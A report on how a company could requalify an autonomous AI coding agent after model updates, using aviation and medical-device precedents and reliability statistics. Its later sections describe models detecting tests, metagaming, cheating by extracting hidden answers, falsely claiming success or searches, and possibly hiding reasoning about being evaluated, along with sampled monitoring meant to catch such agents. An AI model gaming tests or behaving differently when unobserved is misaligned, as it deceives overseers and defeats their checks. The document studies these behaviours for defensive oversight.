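| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic | Compute and time to trigger testing, then test results |

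Both EU rules sort changes into two groups. A modification is either substantial or not, and a company is either above the compute threshold or below it. The FDA has more than two grades. A manufacturer can make a minor change and document it internally, make a significant change under an approved plan, or submit a new application, and some high-risk devices have a faster review for minor changes. The FAA also has more than two grades, but it grades a change by how much a person has to learn about it, while the FDA grades a change by how much review the manufacturer needs.

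None of the rules for AI has separate grades for training and checking, as the FAA's rules do. The FDA recommends telling users on the label when an update has changed a device's performance, which is similar to Level A training. A nurse who has learned to doubt a monitor's alarms ought to respond faster once an update makes false alarms less frequent. She may learn of the change from a revised label, but the FDA's guidance has no scale for deciding whether she should also practise with the new version or show that she has understood the change.

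Test results also affect the grade more in aviation. A failed T2 handling test leads to Level E, whatever level the manufacturer proposed. Under an FDA change plan, a failed test can stop an update, but it doesn't place the update in a higher category with its own training and checks. Test results don't affect whether a modification crosses the EU's compute threshold.

The FDA's plans let it approve the tests and pass marks for a series of future updates, whereas the FAA's board agrees in advance how to interpret the tests for only one candidate aircraft. The FDA's approach suits software that changes several times a year, and the manufacturer commits to a standard before it knows how the next version will perform or how much a delay would cost. But the manufacturer must be able to specify the changes in advance. A hospital software company can plan to retrain its own model on new data, but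 a business that rents a model from another developer may not know what is in the next version until it arrives.

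## A graded requalification scheme for AI agents, worked through

The billing company could combine these ideas into one procedure. The numbers in this example are invented, except those taken from a source.

The company's agent maintains the billing software and may merge low-risk changes into the live code before any engineer has read them. A change counts as low-risk if it is easy to reverse and doesn't touch payments or personal data. The agent has merged 5,000 such changes. As far as the company knows, none caused a serious failure, which it defines as a wrong bill, an outage or an action outside the agent's permissions. The developer then releases a new version of the model, and the company adjusts the scaffold at the same time.

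### The difference table

The company borrows the FAA's five letters, but its levels set the minimum evidence it needs before the agent can merge changes alone again.

| Level | What the company does before restoring autonomy |
|---|---|
| A | Records the change and tells the engineers |
| B | Inspects the changed item, for example by reading the rules that enforce a permission |
| C | Tests the agent on tasks that use the changed item, in a copy of the system |
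| D | Compares both versions on whole tasks, tests core behaviour and supervises live work, with partial credit for the old record |
| E | Repeats the whole original qualification, with no credit for the old record |

Level D starts from the full original qualification, as the FAA's differences training does, and the company removes only some of the supervised work. The engineers then list what has changed.

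| Item | Difference | What it could affect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New version, which the developer describes as better at coding and less likely to give up | Everything the agent does | D |
| Tools | A new tool searches the company's past repairs | How the agent chooses a repair | C |
| Permissions | The agent can no longer read customers' addresses | Repairs that used addresses | B |
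| Instructions | "Ask an engineer if unsure" becomes "ask an engineer after two failed attempts" | When the agent stops and asks, on any task | D |
| Reports | The agent posts its reports in a different channel | Where engineers look | A |

The highest-rated item sets the level for the whole update, so the update is Level D. The permission is only Level B because engineers can confirm by inspection that the agent has no other route to the addresses, whereas they can't inspect the effects of a rewritten instruction. A model from a different developer would be Level E, and so would permission to do a new kind of work, though only for that work.

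Under this rule, almost any change to the model's weights makes the whole update a D. The other rows matter more when the weights stay the same. If the company had added only the search tool, the update would be a C, and the engineers might finish testing it in an afternoon.

The rows also show the engineers what to test. The new model is less likely to give up, and the new instruction tells it to wait longer before asking for help. Both changes make the agent less likely to stop and ask, so the engineers should test them together as well as separately.

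### Three tests

The first test is a paired comparison. The company takes 2,000 real faults from its archive and gives them to both versions, each working in a copy of the code as it stood when the fault appeared. As in the FAA's T2 test, the new model first runs in the old scaffold without any adjustment, and then in the new scaffold.

Before the test, the company sets a limit of one percentage point on the net loss. Suppose the old version repairs 1,800 of the faults. The new version fails on 80 of those but repairs 60 that the old one couldn't, for a total of 1,780. The net loss is exactly one point, so the new version passes. The engineers still read all 80 regressions. If 30 of them involve dates, the company can restore autonomy for everything except changes to date handling.

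The second test covers the core behaviours that made it reasonable to stop reading the agent's changes. The agent must stay within its permissions, accurately report what it did and what went wrong, and not tamper with the tests that check its work. The company builds 300 situations in which breaking one of these rules would be tempting. In one, the agent can complete a repair only by using a password that someone left in a file. In another, the fault cannot be fixed, and the agent has to say so.

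A failure here moves the update to Level E, however well the agent did on repairs. A T2 failure does the same for an aircraft, for a similar reason. The old version's record is evidence about the new version only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and a failure on core behaviour shows that they aren't. The company shouldn't dismiss a failure as a one-off, because it can rerun the situation many times and measure how often the agent fails. If the agent passes all 300, the company can be 95 percent confident that it would break a rule in fewer than one in 100 situations like these.

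In the third test, the agent does real work while engineers read each change before it goes live. How many changes they must read depends on how much credit the company gives the old record.

### Partial credit for the old record

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine the results of an earlier trial with a new one. One method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. It multiplies the influence of the old data by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, a weight of 0 leaves only the analyst's initial assumptions, while a weight of 1 counts the old data in full.

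Let *q* be the chance that the agent causes a serious failure on any one task. If tasks are independent, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The power prior raises this to the power *w*, which gives (1 − *q*)<sup>*wn*</sup>, so 5,000 old tasks with a weight of 0.5 count as 2,500. The company then adds *m* new tasks, also without a failure. If it begins by treating every value of *q* as equally likely (a uniform prior), its confidence that *q* is below one in 1,000 is

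1 − 0.999<sup>*wn* + *m* + 1</sup>

This reaches 95 percent when *wn* + *m* is 2,994.

| Weight *w* | What 5,000 old tasks count as | New tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 494 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 2,494 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,994 |

These figures assume no failures. If the agent causes one serious failure during the new tasks, the number needed at a weight of 0.5 rises from 494 to about 2,240.

Choosing the weight takes judgement. According to *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022), analysts usually either ask experts to set it in advance or use a measure of how far the old and new data conflict. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says the question of how much to borrow has been open since the method appeared. Estimating the weight from the data doesn't settle the question either. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting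 Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a common family of statistical models, the estimated weight falls to 0 as data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all. Even when they agree completely, the weight doesn't settle at 1.

The compatibility score from the paired comparison is a poor choice for the weight. The new version kept 1,720 of the old version's 1,800 correct repairs, which gives a score of 0.96, but that score describes ordinary repairs, and the record is supposed to be evidence about rare, serious failures. A high weight can also remove the need for new tasks altogether. With 5,000 old tasks, any weight above about 0.6 does this, and with 30,000, a weight of 0.1 is enough. The company should therefore choose the weight before it sees any results, and set a minimum number of supervised tasks that no record can replace.

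Another weak point is the assumption that the tasks are independent. If 400 of the new tasks are near copies, they provide much less evidence than 400 varied ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't have to assume independence and can include their doubt about it in the calculation.

Even if the agent passes, its failure rate could still be fairly high. If it merges 100 changes a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means a serious failure every 10 days. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 tasks, or more than eight years of work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes the same difficulty in other industries, noting that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges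 that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. The company protects itself against rare failures mainly by letting the agent work alone only on changes that are easy to reverse.

### When the new version is supposed to be better

The developer says the new model is an improvement, which may seem a reason to give the old model's record more weight. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines this argument for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In its method, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, then calculates the worst failure rate compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

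They found that using the old system's record as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. The old record doesn't rule out that the old system was mediocre, in which case the new one might be just good enough to pass the tests but not nearly as good as a clean result suggests. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, and the new system passes 10,000 tests. The new system's expected failure rate is then 1.4 in 10,000 in the worst case, compared with about 0.8 in 10,000 if the old record is used directly.

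The value of the old record depends on how sure the assessor is that the new system is no worse, and any doubt can make the record worthless. With 90 percent confidence, 100,000 clean tests were needed to support a failure rate of 1.1 in 10,000, while a standard calculation that ignores the old system needs only about 40,000. With complete certainty, the old record helped, and the same 100,000 tests supported a rate of 2.6 in 100,000, for which the standard calculation needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods define their results slightly differently.

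The billing company can't be nearly certain that the update hasn't made its agent worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made things worse, and they think it is reasonable to assume that an ordinary bug fix is more likely to help than harm. But the updates to GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra both made some important behaviour worse, and no published record shows how often updates to AI models worsen the failures the company cares about.

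Other industries differ on how much an old system's record counts after a change. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before, which allows an argument from the old system. IEC 61508 is much stricter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021) that it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, which amounts to giving the old system's record a weight of 0. They consider this too harsh, because small changes rarely cause a radical loss of reliability. That may be true of conventional software, but the evidence on model updates is less reassuring, so the strict rule fits them better.

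Salako and colleagues also found that a longer record can eventually increase the amount of new evidence needed. In an example about a self-driving car that moves to a new city, additional clean miles in the old city reduced the number needed in the new one up to roughly 500 million miles, then increased it. An extremely long clean record is evidence that the car was exceptionally safe in the old city, and the assessor's stated beliefs allowed for it being much less safe in the new one. Under the power prior, every additional old task reduces the number of new tasks needed, however long the record.

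A weight of 0.5 is therefore hard to defend when the model has changed, though it might be reasonable when only the scaffold has. For a changed model, 0.1 or 0 would be safer, and the company would then have to supervise at least 2,494 tasks.

### The cost in time

If the agent handles 100 low-risk changes a day, 494 supervised tasks take five days, and the other two tests might add another day. The full set of 2,994 tasks takes about 30 days.

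Whether this scheme is practical for the company depends on how often updates arrive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. If updates arrive every *u* days and requalification takes *r* days, the agent works alone for a share of the time equal to 1 − *r*/*u*. With an update every 60 days, the agent works alone half the time if requalification takes 30 days, and 90 percent of the time if it takes six. At a weight of 0.1, requalification takes about 26 days, so the agent works alone 57 percent of the time.

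Engineers also need time to read the changes. If each change takes 10 minutes, 494 changes take 82 hours and 2,994 take about 500. At six updates a year, the longer version would need more than one full-time engineer.

These costs give the company an incentive to choose a high weight. The difference between six days and 30 comes almost entirely from that weight, which nobody can measure, so there is good reason for someone outside the team that uses the agent to choose it.

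There are better ways to limit the loss of autonomy. The company can keep the old version working alone while engineers supervise the new one on a share of the tasks. It then loses no autonomy, only some of the benefit of the new model. This works only until the developer retires the old version. The company can also skip updates. If it adopts every third version, it repeats the full 30 days of supervision only every 180 days, and the agent works alone 83 percent of the time. Skipping makes each change larger, but at a weight of 0 the company isn't relying on the change being small.

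### Small losses that add up

Quality can also decline gradually over frequent updates. The company's paired comparison allows each version to lose one percentage point against the version before it. If five successive versions each lose one point, all five pass, and the agent's success rate on the archived faults falls from 90 to 85 percent.

To prevent this, the company can adopt the FDA's rule of comparing each version with the original. It keeps the fully qualified version as a fixed base and sets a second limit, such as two points below the base. The third update in the series would then fail. The company should change the base only after another full qualification.

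Comparing each update with a fixed base, rather than with the previous version, also makes a gradual decline easier to detect. In the example, 80 repairs went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 12 between those numbers (the square root of 140), so the observed difference of 20 could well be luck. After five such updates, the agent would be 100 repairs behind the base, which is far too many to explain by chance.

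Credit for past work can build up in the same way. Suppose each version merges 5,000 changes without a serious failure, and the company halves the weight of a record at every update. At the second update, the latest version's record counts as 2,500 tasks and the previous version's as 1,250. The total, 3,750, exceeds the 2,994 required, so the third version could start working alone without any supervised tasks. Each version would have built its record mostly under light supervision, which was allowed because of the previous version's record. Counting only the latest version's record avoids this, and so does the minimum number of supervised tasks.

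### Agents that recognise a test

Replaying archived work would be the quickest way to requalify an agent, since a computer can run 2,994 old tasks in parallel in about a day. But the results can replace supervised live work only if the agent behaves the same way in replays as it does in live work, and AI models can often detect tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found an even larger gap for GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each of several standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as a request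 to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

Some models also think about how to satisfy whoever is grading them. In a March 2026 post, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called this "metagaming". They studied a part of training meant to improve the abilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. During that training, the share of alignment tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training didn't include such tests. They had earlier found that such thoughts affected how often o3 misbehaved.

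One of their tests resembles the company's impossible fault. The researchers ask the model to repair software that it can't repair, then check whether it falsely claims success. Metagaming appeared in 62 percent of attempts late in that stage of training and still appeared in 58 percent after OpenAI finished training the model.

A model can also cheat on a test of ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. It detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating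 as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The billing company should decide before testing how to treat cheating. Under this scheme, an agent that tampers with a test has failed on core behaviour, so it goes to Level E.

A clean result can also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI and Apollo Research had a similar problem with a test in which o3 could falsify a log. From late in that stage of training to release, misbehaviour fell from 95 percent to 0.7 percent, and metagaming fell from 55 percent to 2.7 percent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped writing down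 its thoughts about being tested. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention alignment testing in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, and this drop has the same two possible explanations.

However, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and asking the models directly probably made it look more common than it is in ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding that models' explicit remarks about being tested have a limited effect on their behaviour. The objection therefore justifies giving some test results less weight, but not ignoring them all.

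Pilots also know when an examiner is checking them, and aviation relies on checks anyway. This works partly because a check mainly measures ability. A pilot who can't land with a failed engine can't do it for an examiner either. The company's repair tests are similar, as long as the agent can't find the answers. Core behaviour is different, because any competent agent can stay within its permissions when it wants to pass. The company needs to know whether it does so when nobody is reading its changes. An airline can rely on its pilots' wish to get home safely, but a wrong bill doesn't harm the agent.

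The company can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of these replays as tests, almost the same as for real use. The replays also predicted how common different kinds of misbehaviour would be after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

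Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its tools have to respond as they would have at the time. For OpenAI's coding agent, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools. At first, a third model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, after they gave the imitating model the original work session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. The billing company has its own code history, so it could do much of this for its 2,000 archived faults.

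Even good replays can underestimate failures or miss them entirely. Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while claiming to have searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the replay environment didn't match the real one. They also note that a replay of one million conversations probably won't include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

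Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs are no longer enough to assess behaviour such as deception, and that evaluators need to examine the model's internal workings. Most companies that rent a model can't do that, but they, unlike the developer, control how they supervise the agent's real work.

After the company restores the agent's autonomy, engineers can keep reading a random sample of its changes without giving the agent any sign of which ones they will read. An agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to check would then have to behave well all the time. This works only while the sampling continues, so the sampling has to last as long as the agent's autonomy does rather than end with requalification.

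How much engineers need to read depends on how rare a fault the company wants to catch. If they read 5 percent of the agent's changes, they see about 300 in the 60 days between updates. That gives them a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one change in 100. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 26 percent, and to raise it to 95 percent they would have to read about half of the changes the agent merges.
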